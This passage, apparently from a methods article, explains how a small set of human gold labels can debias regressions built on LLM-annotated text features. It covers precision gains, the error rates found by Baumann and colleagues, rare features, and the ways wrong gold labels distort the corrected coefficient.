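where $\pi$ is the share of texts with gold labels. Each text pulls the coefficient up or down by some amount, and $\rho$ is the correlation between its pull when the regression uses the gold label and its pull when it uses the inferred feature. With 500 gold labels among 10,000 texts, the correction gives the same precision as this many gold labels would on their own:

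| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent number of gold labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 547 |
| 0.5 | 656 |
| 0.7 | 935 |
| 0.9 | 2,169 |

A mediocre annotator therefore saves little human work. The extra precision matters more when the effect is small. Suppose anger raises the score by 0.20, about 31% of comments are angry, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. With 500 gold labels alone, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.25, which is precise enough for most purposes. If the effect were 0.04, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.09 and include zero. With a correlation of 0.7, the correction would narrow it to between 0.005 and 0.075. TeBlunthuis and colleagues sensibly recommend analysing the human labels first, and using an automated classifier only if they don't settle the question.

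Baumann and colleagues were more pessimistic after testing 21 strategies for reducing wrong conclusions. The strategies combined three ways of choosing texts for people to label, three ways of using the labels (alone, mixed with LLM labels, or mixed and corrected) and, when LLM labels were used, three ways of choosing the LLM. Using 100 human labels alone produced differences that didn't exist about 10% of the time. Mixing human and LLM labels without a correction produced them 30% to 38% of the time. One correction, confidence-driven inference, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. But the corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

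With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the LLM led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any strategy that used it. This is compatible with the formula, by which a well-tuned correction should never be less precise than gold labels alone, because the formula holds only for large samples and the study tested different corrections. The datasets were also small. Baumann and colleagues included tasks in which people labelled up to 70% of the texts. At 70%, a correlation of 0.7 adds only as much precision as 17% more gold labels. With the same correlation, an analyst with 100,000 comments and 1,000 gold labels would gain as much precision as from 94% more gold labels. The finding is therefore a good reason to be sceptical of corrections in small collections, but a weaker one in large collections.

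A test with only 100 human labels finds few false differences, but it rarely finds real ones either. When Baumann and colleagues had very few human labels, adding labels from a strong LLM reduced the overall number of wrong conclusions.

If a feature is rare, a random sample may contain too few examples of it. For instance, if 1% of comments contain a threat, a random sample of 500 will include about five threats, too few to estimate reliably how often the annotator misses them. The analyst can instead have people label a larger share of the comments that the annotator flagged. If it flagged 200 of 10,000 comments, people could label 150 of those and 350 of the other 9,800. The analyst must then weight each labelled comment by the number of comments it represents, which is about 1.3 for the flagged ones and 28 for the others. A single missed threat among the 350 would count as 28 threats,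 so the estimate can still be imprecise.

Each additional feature also adds labelling work, because Predict-Then-Debias needs gold labels for every inferred feature on the same texts. With 30 features and 500 comments, that is 15,000 human judgements. Correcting only the most interesting feature can leave its coefficient wrong, because errors in the other features can still shift it, as the example with anger and exclamation marks shows. A short list of features that people have labelled well is therefore usually more informative than a long list that nobody has checked.

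### Gold labels that are wrong

All of these methods try to estimate the coefficient that the analyst would get if people had labelled every text, which will be wrong if people's labels are wrong. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that human annotators make no mistakes, and Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the gold labels. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the remaining labels more reliable but left out the hardest cases.

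Random human mistakes shrink the corrected coefficient, just as an annotator's mistakes do. If the gold labels have a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of 0.95, a true effect of 0.20 is estimated as 0.17, no matter how many texts people label. Taking the majority label from several people for each text reduces this shrinkage.

A majority vote doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share. Suppose the workers who provide the gold labels mark harmless tweets in African American English as angry, and the classifier being explained gives those tweets high scores. If an LLM annotator correctly labels the tweets as calm, the correction would treat its labels as errors because they disagree with the gold labels. The corrected coefficient would then overstate the effect of anger, and its confidence interval would not account for the mistake.

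The gold labels can also be accurate but describe the wrong property. If the classifier responds to anger words but people label expressed anger, the correction will give a good estimate of how scores differ between angry and calm comments. It will not show that the words cause the difference, and more of these labels would only make the estimate more precise.
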